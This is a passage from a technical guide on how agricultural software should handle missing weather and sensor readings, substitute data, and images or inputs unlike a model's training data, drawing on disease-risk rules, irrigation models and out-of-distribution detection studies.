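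A good set of codes also keeps partial information. The Canadian climate-data codes that rOpenSci distributes include one for "precipitation occurred, amount uncertain" and another for a missing temperature that was certainly above zero. For a disease model, knowing that rain fell is often more useful than knowing how much, because a light shower is enough to wet a leaf.

### How a gap hides an apple scab infection

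The Oregon IPM Center's *Hourly Weather and Plant Disease Risk Models* includes the code for its apple scab rule. For each hour the leaves are wet, the program adds the temperature in °F minus 30 to a running total, except that it adds 36 above 66°F and nothing below freezing. A separate counter tracks consecutive dry hours, and the total resets to zero when that counter exceeds 8.8. Below 175, the display is green and reports no scab. From 175 it warns that scab is near, above 204 it reports scab, and above 275 it reports a scab cycle.

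At 50°F, each wet hour adds 20, so a wet night of 14 hours brings the total to 280 and triggers the most serious warning. Suppose the station loses its connection after five hours. The code treats any wetness value below 1 as dry, and it is written in Perl, which treats a missing value as zero in numerical comparisons. The program would therefore count the remaining nine hours as dry and reset the total to 0 on the ninth. The grower would see a green "no scab" label on the morning after a serious infection.

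The result depends on which value is missing and on the code that stands in for it:

| What the program receives for the last nine hours | Total | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, 50°F (the true readings) | 280 | Scab cycle |
| No wetness reading | 0 | No scab |
| Wetness coded −9999 | 0 | No scab |
| Wet, but no temperature | 100 | No scab |
| Wet, with temperature coded 999 | 424 | Scab cycle |

The length of the gap matters too. If the station lost only the last eight hours, the dry-hour counter would not pass 8.8, so the total would stay at 120. The Center's pear scab rule resets the total only after more than 11.8 dry hours, so it would keep the partial total from the same night, but the display would still be green.

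These lines are only part of the program, so they do not show that the live system fails in this way. According to its log, the Center added a feature in April 2011 that replaces missing and out-of-range hourly readings with estimates from nearby stations. Users can switch it off, but when it is on, the scab rule may never receive a missing reading. The rule itself does not test for missing readings, so anyone who copies it into another product must first check how the live system screens for them.

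A simple fix is to run the rule twice, first treating every missing hour as dry and then treating every one as wet, at the last known temperature. If both runs give the same message, the gap doesn't matter and the software can answer as usual. Here they give 0 and 280, so the software cannot determine whether there was an infection and should look for a substitute or use its default. The same method would suit the brown rot model that Coop and Barker describe in *Monilinia brown rot infection risk model*, since it also adds up temperature over moist periods.

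### Choosing a substitute

The usual order of preference for substitute weather data is a nearby station, then an interpolated grid, then a forecast, then a climate average. An interpolated grid is a map of estimates calculated by software for places between stations, often with a correction for altitude. The Oregon log lists four substitutes that were in use by March 2014 for missing daily temperatures: a gridded estimate, an estimate from the Center's hourly data, the site's 30-year history and, as a last resort, an older method of averaging over time.

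Virginia Tech tells growers whose sensors fail in the middle of scab season to use the nearest working station until they repair their own. The Oregon IPM Center's *Potato / Tomato Late Blight Risk* page suggests comparing results for several nearby stations. This is a sensible precaution, because if the results for three stations around the farm all show low risk, it matters less which station most resembles the farm.

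A comparison in the American Midwest found that the right order depends on which measurement is missing. In *Validation of Site-Specific Estimation of Weather Variables in the Upper Midwest*, Wegulo, Gleason and colleagues recorded hourly weather at 15 stations in Iowa, Illinois and Nebraska from May to September of 1997, 1998 and 1999. They compared it with estimates for the same sites from SkyBit, a commercial service that calculated local weather from government and military data.

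SkyBit's temperature estimates were good, with the daily mean within 0.2°C, but its moisture estimates were much less accurate. It underestimated the time with humidity above 90% by 4.2 hours a day on average, and by as much as 7.5 hours at one site. It also reported rain on a dry day 612 times in 5,236 days.

Leaf wetness was only 1.3 hours a day too low on average, because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out over a summer. The mean absolute error, which ignores direction, ranged from 6.7 to 8.6 hours a day at the stations in Iowa and Illinois. The absolute error is the relevant measure for a scab decision, which depends on one particular night.

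Wegulo and colleagues then ran several disease-warning systems on both sets of data:

| Warning system | Main input | With on-site data | With estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Days, potato early blight | Temperature | Reference spray dates | Equally accurate dates |
| BLITECAST, potato late blight | Hours above 90% humidity | 85 severity points | 11 severity points |
| TOM-CAST, tomato diseases | Leaf wetness and temperature | 4.7 sprays a season | 3.7 sprays a season |
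| Citrus fruit drop model | Rain | 1.7 sprays | 2.3 sprays |

Under BLITECAST, the first spray is due at 18 points, so a total of 11 would not trigger it. In the worst case, the estimates delayed the spray by 68 days, and in a blight year a grower could lose the whole crop to such a delay.

The comparison also shows when a distant station is better than a calculated estimate. For temperature, SkyBit was more accurate than a real station 71 km away, the shortest distance between any two stations in the study. For humidity, a real station was more accurate than SkyBit up to 585 km away. For leaf wetness, real stations were more accurate at every distance tested, but a correction based partly on wind speed reversed that result. With the correction, TOM-CAST recommended 5 sprays, close to the 4.7 from on-site data.

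Weather models have improved since 1999, so designers should not put these figures straight into a new product, but they can copy the method. While the farm's own sensor is working, the software should also collect the substitute data it would use if the sensor failed. It will then have a record of the substitute's errors at that farm and can correct for any regular bias. Apple growers in Maine have used interpolated weather data since 1997, and the University of Maine's *Maine Agricultural Weather Center Evaluation of Interpolated Weather Data* reports that informal checks of bloom dates went very well. Bloom depends mostly on temperature, however, so these checks give little evidence of how well the data predict leaf wetness. The project planned a proper comparison of disease estimates at ten sites.

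Forecasts and climate averages come last. For dates more than seven days ahead, Upper and Coop let users choose from options including seasonal forecasts, the average of the last ten years and last year's data. Any of these can be reasonable for a running total of warmth, which changes slowly, but a climate average is a poor substitute for daily rainfall data. If it rains 9 mm on each of ten days in a typical June, the average is 3 mm a day, and a disease model that receives 3 mm every day will calculate a month of continuously wet leaves.

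Substitutes can also fail together. In March 2026 the Oregon IPM Center reported that a power outage had disrupted its network for 48 hours and left weather data and forecasts missing. Software on the farm needs at least one substitute that does not depend on the network, and for irrigation a thermometer is enough.

### Estimating crop water use from incomplete weather

Irrigation software usually starts from reference evapotranspiration, or ETo, the depth of water that a well-watered grass surface would lose in a day. It multiplies this by a coefficient for the crop and its growth stage. The standard guide is FAO Irrigation and Drainage Paper 56, which Allen, Pereira, Raes and Smith wrote for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1998. Its method, the Penman–Monteith equation, needs temperature, solar radiation, humidity and wind. The paper gives a rule for filling in any of the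 last three that is missing.

An inland site at 40° north might have a high of 30°C and a low of 14°C on a July day. The radiation rule uses Ra, the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Ra depends only on latitude and date, so it can always be calculated. In this example it is 40.8 megajoules per square metre.

| Missing input | FAO-56 substitute | On this day |
|---|---|---|
| Solar radiation | A nearby station's value, or k × √(high − low) × Ra, with k about 0.16 inland and 0.19 near the coast | 0.16 × 4 × 40.8 = 26.1 MJ/m² |
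| Humidity | Assume that the dew point equals the night's low; in dry regions, set it 2–3°C lower | Dew point of 14°C |
| Wind | A nearby station's value, or 2 m/s | 2 m/s |

The radiation rule works because clear skies bring hot afternoons and cold nights, while cloud narrows the temperature gap. The humidity rule assumes that the air cools overnight until dew forms, so it needs adjusting in a desert. The wind speed of 2 m/s is a worldwide average and can be badly wrong on an exposed hillside.

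If only temperature is available, the paper also allows the Hargreaves formula:

ETo = 0.0023 × (mean temperature + 17.8) × √(high − low) × Ra

Ra has to be in millimetres of water for this, so the software multiplies it by 0.408 and gets 16.6. The mean temperature is 22°C and the square root of the 16-degree range is 4. ETo is therefore 0.0023 × 39.8 × 4 × 16.6, or 6.1 mm. Mid-season tomatoes have a coefficient of 1.15, so they need about 7 mm.

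The formula tends to underestimate ETo when the wind averages more than 3 m/s and overestimate it in humid air. The paper advises checking the formula against the full equation in each new region. Thermometer errors also matter more with this formula. If the sensor reads 2°C too high in the afternoon, the calculated ETo rises to 6.6 mm, an error of 9%. FAO has been revising the 1998 paper, so a designer should take the constants from the current edition.

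### Gaps that come with storms and power cuts

Most simple methods of filling a gap assume that the missing hours resemble the recorded ones. Statisticians call a gap ignorable if, given the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. *Spatio-temporal data fusion for the analysis of in situ and remote sensing* (2024) treats gaps in satellite images as ignorable, on the grounds that their causes, such as cloud, are separate from the quantity being measured.

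A rain gauge that fails in a thunderstorm breaks this assumption. Suppose 60 mm of rain falls in June, 40 mm of it on a day when lightning cuts the gauge's power. The other 29 days get 20 mm in total, or about 0.7 mm a day. Software that fills the gap with this average records less than 21 mm for the month. An irrigation program using that total would apply about 39 mm of water that the soil has already received as rain.

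Other failures follow the same pattern. Batteries tend to fail on cold nights, when frost alarms run on them, and a heatwave can overload the electricity grid when crops use the most water. In the scab calculation, a storm that cuts the connection also wets the leaves, so the missing hours are more likely than average to be wet.

The software can reduce the bias by recording why a value is missing. If the power failed during a storm, the substitute value should come from a station that kept working through it, never from the average of the surrounding dry days. If no such station exists, a disease model should assume the missing hours were wet.

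This kind of gap also makes substitute values look more accurate in tests than they are in use. *Predicting missing values in spatio-temporal satellite data* (2016) found that the parts of the season with the most missing pixels also had the most variable values, which are harder to predict, and that errors grew as the share of missing pixels rose. A designer who tests substitutes by deleting random hours from a calm month will underestimate the error, so deleting whole stormy days is a better test.

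### Adjusting the advice and stopping in time

An estimated value should not lead to the same advice as a measured one. *Online Predictive Control for Daily Irrigation in Open-Field Agriculture* (Goedhart, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, gives the standard way to calculate how long the tomatoes that need 7 mm a day can go without irrigation. The total available water is the difference between the soil's water content when full and at the point where plants wilt, multiplied by the root depth. If those contents are 30% and 15% and the roots reach 600 mm, this comes to 90 mm. Plants can use only part of it without stress, commonly about half, which leaves 45 mm.

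Suppose the soil probe fails when the soil is 20 mm short of full. At 7 mm a day, the shortage reaches 41 mm after three days and 48 mm after four, so the software would irrigate on the third evening to stay below the 45 mm limit. But if the crop could be using 25% more water than estimated, or 8.75 mm a day, the shortage could pass 45 mm during the third day, so the software should irrigate on the second evening. The farmer may use the water a day earlier than necessary, but that is a minor drawback compared with crop stress.

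To decide whether to spray, the software has to convert the error in estimated wetness into a probability of infection. An error of seven wet hours, typical of the comparison by Wegulo and colleagues, changes the scab rule's total by 140 points at 50°F. If the total is 190 with estimated wetness, the true total could be between 50 and 330, a range that includes all four of the rule's messages. The software can estimate the probability from past seasons in which the farm had both real and estimated readings. If infection followed on 12 of the 60 occasions when the estimated total was near 190, the probability is 20%. That is well above the 6.7% threshold for the $40 spray, so the software should advise spraying, although the rule's own message is only that scab is near.

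The farmer should be able to see which inputs are estimates. In September 2011, a weather network asked the Oregon IPM Center to stop displaying the network's readings beside the model results. The Center complied, but it urged extra caution with any model whose weather inputs users cannot see.

The time limit depends on how fast the error builds up. If the daily estimate of water use can be wrong by 1.75 mm and the decision can tolerate an error of 10 mm, the estimate can replace the probe for less than six days. An old reading alone can be used for only a day and a half, but the estimate lasts much longer because temperature readings are still arriving. This is an upper limit, because weather data will not show a leaking pipe or a blocked emitter. When the limit is reached, the software should ask someone to dig and look, or switch to the default.

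For overnight wetness, an error of seven hours can change the answer on the first night, so there may be no safe period for treating the substitute as equivalent to the sensor.

### Models that tolerate a missing source

It may not be obvious how to replace a missing input in a machine-learning model. Many crop models combine optical satellite images, radar images, weather and altitude, and a standard neural network needs all of them for every prediction. Clouds interrupt the optical images, but radar works through cloud. In *AgroBench*, 12.2% of optical observations were missing, while no radar values were.

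*Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024) describes four ways to handle a data source that becomes unavailable at prediction time. The software can fill in a constant, copy the values from a similar training example, reconstruct the missing data with another model, or ignore the source. *Densification and forecasting of Sentinel-2 time series* (2026) reconstructs missing optical images and maps the uncertainty in each one. Adding radar data improved the results moderately but consistently.

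When Mena and colleagues removed sensors in 2024, an ensemble lost the least accuracy of the approaches they tested. An ensemble trains a separate model on each source and averages the predictions of those available. With all sensors working, however, it was less accurate than a conventional model. Its F1 score for recognising crop types was 0.605, against 0.648 for the conventional model. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect.) When estimating vegetation moisture, it explained 31% of the variation, against 71% for the conventional model.

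Their measure of robustness partly hides this. It compares a model's error with a sensor missing to its error with all sensors present, so a poor model can score well because losing a sensor makes it only slightly worse. Someone choosing a system should ask for the actual error in both conditions and how often each occurs.

Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2025), in *Missing Data as Augmentation in the Earth Observation Domain*, largely avoided this trade-off for crop recognition. They trained a model on every combination of data sources (15 combinations for four sources) and had it merge only the sources present. They didn't fill gaps with zero because its meaning depends on how the data is scaled. Zero means a dry day in raw rainfall data, but an average value once the data has been centred on its average, as is common. With all four sources, their simplest version reached an F1 of 0.686, compared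 with 0.650 for the best competing method. Without optical images, its F1 fell to 0.549, while that of a method trained to handle only missing dates fell to 0.336.

For vegetation moisture, the same version explained 63% of the variation with all six sources. With optical images alone, it still produced a number, but its predictions were far worse than guessing the average every time. The software therefore needs a list of the combinations of sources that passed their tests, and it should not answer when the available combination is not on the list.

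A missing data source can also change individual answers more than the overall score suggests. In one of the crop experiments, removing radar changed the predicted crop type in 12.5% of cases. If a field's label changes because radar data are missing, the system should tell the farmer, who may otherwise think something has happened in the field.

No single model is best for every kind of missing data. Mena, Arenas and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data*. The best one at recognising crop types without optical images scored 65.2 out of 100, down from 73.2 with all the data. At recognising tree species, the same design scored 68.0 with all the data and 27.1 without aerial photographs.

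They also found that extra sources sometimes don't help. One model improved from 71.2 to 73.1 when they removed the weather data. A separate model trained on optical images alone scored 72.8, almost as high as the best model with all four sources. If a designer knows which source is likely to fail, a small backup model for that case may be better than one large model for every case. Mena and colleagues give similar advice for when only one source will be available.

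All of these experiments removed a source artificially and then measured how well the model recognised crops, trees or moisture, not the quality of the advice a farmer would have received. The gaps were unrelated to the weather, unlike real gaps in optical images, so the loss of accuracy on a farm could be larger.

### Starting without field history

A new field has no past readings, so a model lacks every value it would normally learn from them. Borrowing a model from elsewhere is risky. Goedhart points out that growing tomatoes in Spain is quite different from growing sugarcane in Mozambique, and that sensor networks for collecting new data can be too expensive in poorer regions. The Delft thesis therefore tests an irrigation controller that starts with no field data and learns during the season.

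The controller tracks the shortage of water in the root zone with a simple daily equation:

D(k) = c₁D(k−1) + c₂ETc(k) + c₃P(k) + c₄I(k) + c₅S(k)

D(k) is the shortage at the end of day k in millimetres, ETc is the water the crop used, P is rain, I is irrigation, and S is the excess that drains away or runs off. The five coefficients describe how this field responds. Usually an engineer estimates them from earlier seasons, but here the software adjusts them after each measurement using recursive least squares.

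Suppose the shortage is 80 mm, the crop uses 7 mm and the farmer applies 10 mm. Assuming all the water reaches the roots, the model predicts a shortage of 77 mm. If the probe then shows 79 mm, the software adjusts the coefficients slightly to bring the next prediction closer. One reading isn't enough to determine whether the crop used more water than expected or some of the irrigation missed the roots. The software needs data from days with and without irrigation to separate the two, and data from rainy days to estimate the effect of rain.

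The controller uses these predictions to keep the shortage within a safe band, and estimates during the season how wide that band can be. Goedhart tested it in AquaCrop, a crop simulator, on simulated sugarcane in southern Mozambique. It performed about as well as a fixed controller that had historical data and knowledge of the crop, but did not consistently beat a well-configured one. A version that chose when to measure needed around 65% fewer soil-moisture readings, with little loss of performance.

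This is encouraging for farms with few sensors, but a simulated season is easier than a real one. If a probe got stuck in a real field, the controller would learn that irrigation has no effect and might apply more and more water. The fault checks therefore have to run before the learning step, and the coefficients should stay fixed whenever a reading fails a check. In the first weeks, before the software has data from much rain or irrigation, a grower would also be wise to keep to a fixed watering schedule and compare it with the controller's recommendations.

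## Recognising cases unlike the training data

A model can have no basis for diagnosing a plant, even from a complete, sharp and correctly dated photograph, if none of its training images showed the disease. Checks for faulty sensors will not catch this, so the software needs a separate measure of how much a case differs from the training data. Researchers have tested several such measures on images of leaves and insects. The best of them work well on photographs unrelated to the crop but less well on new diseases of a familiar crop, which matter more because few farmers will submit unrelated photographs.

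### Why a classifier always names a class

The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class in its training data. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If z_c is the logit for class c, then

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum covers every known class. The probabilities always add up to 1, which is why the classifier for ten tomato diseases had no way to report an eleventh.

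A classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a classifier with five apple-leaf classes gives a scabby leaf a logit of 9 for scab and 2 for each of the others. Softmax converts these logits to a 99.6% probability of scab. A photograph of a flower then gets 2 for scab and −5 for each of the others. Every logit is 7 lower, so the flower matches all five classes far less well. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which haven't changed, so the classifier again reports 99.6% for scab.

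More training on apple leaves may not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar images. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, cites a theoretical result that networks using ReLUs, a very common component, can give arbitrarily high softmax confidence to images unlike their training data.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

A detector reduces each case to one number, which should be higher for unfamiliar cases. The simplest detector uses the highest softmax probability:

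S = 1 − max p_c

This requires no extra computation, since the classifier already calculates the probabilities, but it misses the flower. It will miss anything that resembles one known class more than the others, even if the resemblance is poor.

A designer can replace softmax with independent yes/no outputs, one for each class:

q_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)), with S = 1 − max q_c

Each output estimates whether the image shows one class, independently of the others, so all five can be low at once. The designer has to retrain the classifier to get such outputs, but doesn't need unfamiliar images to do it. A new disease whose spots resemble scab can still get a high scab output and be treated as familiar.

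Energy uses the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E = −log Σ exp(z_c)

The scabby leaf in the example has an energy of −9.0 and the flower −2.0, although their softmax probabilities are identical. Familiar images should have low energy. But a blurred photograph of ordinary scab may produce small logits and look unfamiliar, and a new disease with bold spots may produce large logits and look familiar.

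Distance to the training images is a measure that does not use the logits at all. Just before the final layer, the network reduces each photograph to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. The software stores the embeddings of the training images and finds those nearest to the new photograph. With cosine distance and five neighbours, the score is

S = (1/5) Σ [1 − cos(f, f_i)]

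where f is the new embedding and f_1 to f_5 are the nearest stored ones. This detector misses any difference that the embedding leaves out. Training a network to separate five diseases does nothing to preserve the detail that would mark a sixth.

### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers run it on familiar and unfamiliar images and compare the scores. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank unfamiliar images as the more familiar ones.

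FPR95 measures performance at a single cut-off, usually the one at which the software accepts 95% of familiar images. It is the share of unfamiliar images that the software also accepts at that cut-off. At an FPR95 of 0.30, the software would still give 30 of every 100 photographs of unknown diseases the name of a known one. Some researchers instead set the cut-off to reject 95% of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar images rejected. The two versions can give quite different numbers for the same software, so a buyer comparing products should ask each supplier which one it used.

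AUROC covers every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use, and it does not measure whether the classifier names familiar diseases correctly. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) "vigorously" discourages using it to judge a system that has to both name familiar diseases and recognise unfamiliar cases.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Shah compared these scores on 15,675 photographs from Plant Pathology 2021, a public competition dataset. Each showed a healthy apple leaf or one with scab, rust, powdery mildew or frog-eye leaf spot. The classifier was ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network already trained on everyday images, which Shah trained further on 8,527 of the leaf photographs. For unfamiliar cases, Shah used 8,041 images of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers.

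Some of the methods also learn from examples of unfamiliar images. For these, Shah used 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of assorted images that tend to fool classifiers. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the five classes when it receives such a picture. Energy fine-tuning adds a penalty to the normal training objective:

max(0, E_leaf − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E_other)²

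The training loss penalises the classifier for giving leaves an energy above m_in or other pictures an energy below m_out. Shah set each limit to the median energy that the original classifier gave that group. The WOODS method learns from an unlabelled mixture of leaves and other pictures, such as the uploads a working app accumulates.

| Method | Unfamiliar images in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
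|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
| Energy, no retraining | None | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.934 |
| Independent yes/no outputs | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| WOODS | Unlabelled mixture | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.916 |
| Outlier exposure | Labelled | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Labelled | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
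| Extra class for "unfamiliar" | Labelled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.944 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for the five leaf classes, giving a rare disease the same weight as a common one. It stayed between 0.916 and 0.944, so better detection came with little or no loss of accuracy on familiar leaves. With softmax, the classifier tended to be more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Independent outputs raised the AUROC on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794 without extra images, so they are a sensible starting point for a new classifier.

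The distance result is more useful for someone who already has a classifier. Shah measured the distance from each flower to its five nearest training leaves in the original network's embedding, which gave an AUROC of 0.81. The embedding separated most flowers from leaves, but that information was lost in the softmax output. After energy fine-tuning, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.98.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and some of its claims don't match its figures. The AUROC of softmax on flowers is 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the text. The two numbers add up to almost 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score, but Shah does not explain the difference. Either way, softmax is close to useless for flowers. Shah also calls the energy score without retraining a meaningful improvement over softmax, but in the table it gains 0.034 on cars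 and 0.002 on textures, and loses 0.011 on flowers. The FPR95 for flowers falls from 1.000 to 0.212 with energy fine-tuning, but Shah does not specify which version of the measure this is.

Designers have good reason to try the extra class as well as outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning, since all three use pictures that are easy to get. Shah sets the extra class aside as an upper bound, arguing that designers rarely have labelled unfamiliar images from the start, but the other two methods used the same 1,600 pictures and the same knowledge that none of them belonged to the leaf classes.

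Its near-perfect scores also reflect an easy test. A classifier can reject cars, textures and flowers by learning what an apple leaf looks like, but that would not help it recognise an apple leaf with a sixth disease as unfamiliar. Shah did not test any such disease. The original dataset contained rarer classes and leaves with more than one disease, which would have made a harder test, but Shah removed them to simplify the task.

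### Diseases the classifier has not learned

In *PEOS-Net*, Jansi and Kavitha (2026) trained a tomato leaf classifier on 7,200 photographs of healthy leaves and seven kinds of damage. They then tested it on 800 images from the same categories and 1,000 images of two diseases left out of training, mosaic virus and yellow leaf curl virus. The photographs came from PlantVillage, a widely used public collection of images taken under controlled conditions.

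Averaged over five training runs, the highest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.83. PEOS-Net reached 0.87 by combining energy with the distance to the centre of the nearest class, but its accuracy on the familiar classes was lower, at 93.9% against 96.5%. Jansi and Kavitha therefore also report OSCR, which counts a familiar image only if the software both accepts it and names it correctly. PEOS-Net's advantage over softmax is about 0.02 on OSCR, compared with about 0.04 on AUROC.

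The detector accepted most images of unknown diseases despite an AUROC above 0.8. In one run, Jansi and Kavitha set a cut-off that should reject about 5% of familiar leaves. With energy alone, which had an AUROC of 0.84, the software accepted 741 of the 1,000 images of unknown diseases. With distance alone, it accepted 934. A stricter cut-off would catch more unknown diseases but also reject more familiar leaves. To catch 95% of the unknown images, the combined detector had to reject almost half of the familiar ones on average.

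Shah's study and this one measured different distances, which may explain why the distance score was weaker here. Jansi and Kavitha used the distance to a class centre, and the images within each class varied widely. Two images of the same class were on average 19.8 units apart, compared with 22.8 for two images of different classes. An unknown leaf can therefore be as close to a class centre as many of that class's own images are.

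Even these results may flatter the method. Jansi and Kavitha chose how to weight the two scores using another 1,000 images of the same two diseases, and a designer will not have photographs of a disease that nobody has anticipated. Mosaic and leaf curl also tend to discolour or distort the whole leaf, whereas most of the familiar classes produce spots. Another spotting disease might well be harder to detect. Jansi and Kavitha acknowledge that the figures could be specific to these two diseases. (The paper also gives the AUROC of its main model as 0.861 in one place and 0.871 in another.)

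An easier task on the same collection can produce much higher figures. In *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained networks on healthy leaves of 12 crops and treated all 26 diseased classes as unfamiliar. For a convolutional network (the same general type as ResNet-18) trained on all the available healthy images, the energy score alone had an AUROC of 0.967. Adding two distance scores raised it to 0.997. This task only requires detecting that a leaf is not healthy, which is useful for an alarm. The results do not show that software could distinguish an eleventh tomato disease from the ten it was trained to recognise.

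One of the added scores addresses a weakness of distance detectors, which is that training a network on leaves may remove general visual detail. Dong and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training image both in the network trained on leaves and in a copy from before that training, which may still hold this detail. The combined score helped most when images were scarce, raising the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.833 with two training images per class.

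Small differences between such figures are unreliable. The same network's energy score fell from 0.882 with eight images per class to 0.742 with sixteen, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the random choice of images and unstable training. Their results table also gives identical baseline figures for two training methods, which looks like a copying error.

### Insects outside the list

An unfamiliar insect can be more urgent than an unfamiliar leaf because the software may identify an invasive species as a harmless local one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms for Robust Insect Classification*, Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2024) started with about 2 million images of 142 insect classes that matter to North American farming. Their unfamiliar images included 56,487 photographs of other insects, as well as plants and other wildlife, everyday objects and human faces.

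Saadati and colleagues compared softmax, energy and distance to the nearest class centre as ways to detect unfamiliar images. Energy did best overall. They recommend using it with a large network called RegNetY32, a combination that had an AUROC of 0.72. At the best cut-off, a grower would get no answer for 31% of familiar insects and a wrong name for 31% of unfamiliar images, though the paper calls this an excellent insect classifier.

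They also trained 45 classifiers with accuracies from 80% to 97.5% and tested them on images without insects. For the two largest network designs, greater accuracy on known insects did not improve detection of these images using the energy score. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore no evidence that the product can recognise when a pest is unknown to it.

A designer cannot judge by eye which images will be hard to reject. Saadati and colleagues found that the energy and distance scores did particularly well on everyday objects, which look very different from the training images, and on the unlisted insects, which look very similar to them. They suggest that similarity to the images used in earlier training may help. In Shah's test, cars were about as hard as flowers for most methods to reject. A test set should therefore include the odd pictures that users actually send, even those that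 look easy to reject.

All these detectors work on whole images. A robot in a greenhouse may also have to find the diseased patch within a larger scene, which is harder. According to *Deep Metric Learning-Based Strawberry Disease Detection With Unknowns*, the technology for this is far from practical for difficult plant diseases.

### New farms, cameras and weeds

Domain shift occurs when the classes stay the same but the images change, as when wheat rust is photographed at dusk through a cracked lens. A move to a new farm can also cause it, as *Open Set Self and Across Domain Adaptation for Tomato Disease Recognition* points out for tomatoes. *Embracing limited and imperfect training datasets* notes that real cases may often combine domain shift with unknown classes. The classifier may still be right under domain shift, so a detector that rejects every photograph from a new phone would discard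 correct answers.

A model may also be badly wrong about images unlike its training data. *WeedNet* (2025), a weed classifier trained largely on iNaturalist photographs, correctly identified between 25.7% and 72.3% of the images in each of nine outside datasets. The lowest figure was for a dataset of seedlings, the stage at which growers most want to spray. A weed that the model can identify when mature may look quite different when it has only two leaves.

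Fine-tuning on local photographs can largely solve this. A small sample of the seedling images raised WeedNet's accuracy on that dataset from 25.7% to 86.3%, and a sample twice the size raised it to 91.3%. So when a detector rejects many images from one farm, the designer should have someone label a few of them for fine-tuning rather than raise the cut-off, which would only hide the problem.

Weeds also vary so much between regions that no fixed list will suit every field. *Towards Unsupervised Weed Scouting for Agricultural Robotics* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2017) describes software designed to work without one. The software grouped similar plants in images from a field robot, and it separated cotton from grasses without training on either. A person could then name each group instead of each plant, although a rare weed may end up inside a larger group.

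A newer approach is to let the grower name the weed. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) takes a species name and marks the matching plants in an image. In selected examples, it located species absent from the data used in its final stages of training, but these examples do not show how often it fails. A designer would also have to test what happens when the grower names a weed that is not in the field, because marking the crop instead could do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

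### Unfamiliar rows of numbers

Models for yield and irrigation usually take a row of numbers and return an amount. They don't output class probabilities, so a detector for unfamiliar cases has to examine the inputs.

Models behave differently outside the range they were trained on. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, cannot predict more than the largest value in its training data. Suppose the highest daily water use in that data was 7 mm, and a heatwave now brings ten days of 9 mm. The forest will predict at most 7 mm a day, so by the end the soil will be at least 20 mm drier than the software calculates. Designers sometimes use disagreement among the trees as a warning, but this can fail here because each tree predicts from the hottest days in its own data, and those values may be similar across trees. A linear model will extend its trend to the hotter days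 even if the crop's water use no longer follows it.

It is better to flag an input only when it is far enough outside its historical range to change the recommendation. Flagging every input outside its range produces too many warnings when there are few seasons and many inputs. If the climate is stable and the record covers 20 seasons, a given input has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of setting a new high or low next season. With ten unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. A system that abstained whenever this happened would give no recommendation in most years, and a warming climate would make abstentions more frequent.

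Range checks also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance, which Saadati and colleagues used for insects, can detect these. For two inputs it is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the distances of the inputs from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose warm springs in a district are usually dry, so that r between temperature and rainfall is −0.8. A spring 1.5 standard deviations warmer and 1.5 drier than average has a D of 1.6. If it is equally warm but 1.5 standard deviations wetter, D is 4.7. Each input is equally unusual in both springs, but only the warm, wet spring breaks the pattern.

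In 2016 France had its worst wheat loss in more than half a century, and yield forecasts failed to anticipate it. *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss in the breadbasket of France* (Ben-Ari et al., 2018) attributes the loss to an abnormally warm late autumn followed by an abnormally wet spring.

With ten inputs, the formula requires the designer to estimate 55 variances and covariances, and 20 seasons of data are too few for that. An agronomist can instead choose two or three combinations of inputs that matter for the decision, such as heat during flowering together with dry soil.

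When the inputs are categories, the software can count how often each combination occurs in its records. For Wu's question, it would have looked up the combination of sesame, fomesafen and spraying over the whole crop. With 40 crops, 60 products and 4 methods, there are 9,600 combinations, and most will have no records. The software can't tell which of these unrecorded combinations are harmful and which are safe. Even a common combination may be harmful, since farmers can repeat a mistake.

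A sequence of days can be unlike the training data even when each day looks normal on its own. An example is a 25-day dry spell when the longest in the training data lasted 14 days. The software should therefore also check running totals and the length of spells, at least for rain, accumulated warmth and soil water.

### Holding out whole seasons

A random split of the data gives a poor test of how a model will perform in a new season. Neighbouring fields have nearly the same weather in a given summer, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has already learned from the season it is supposed to predict. A dataset of 5,000 fields over 20 seasons has 100,000 rows but only 20 examples of a season's weather.

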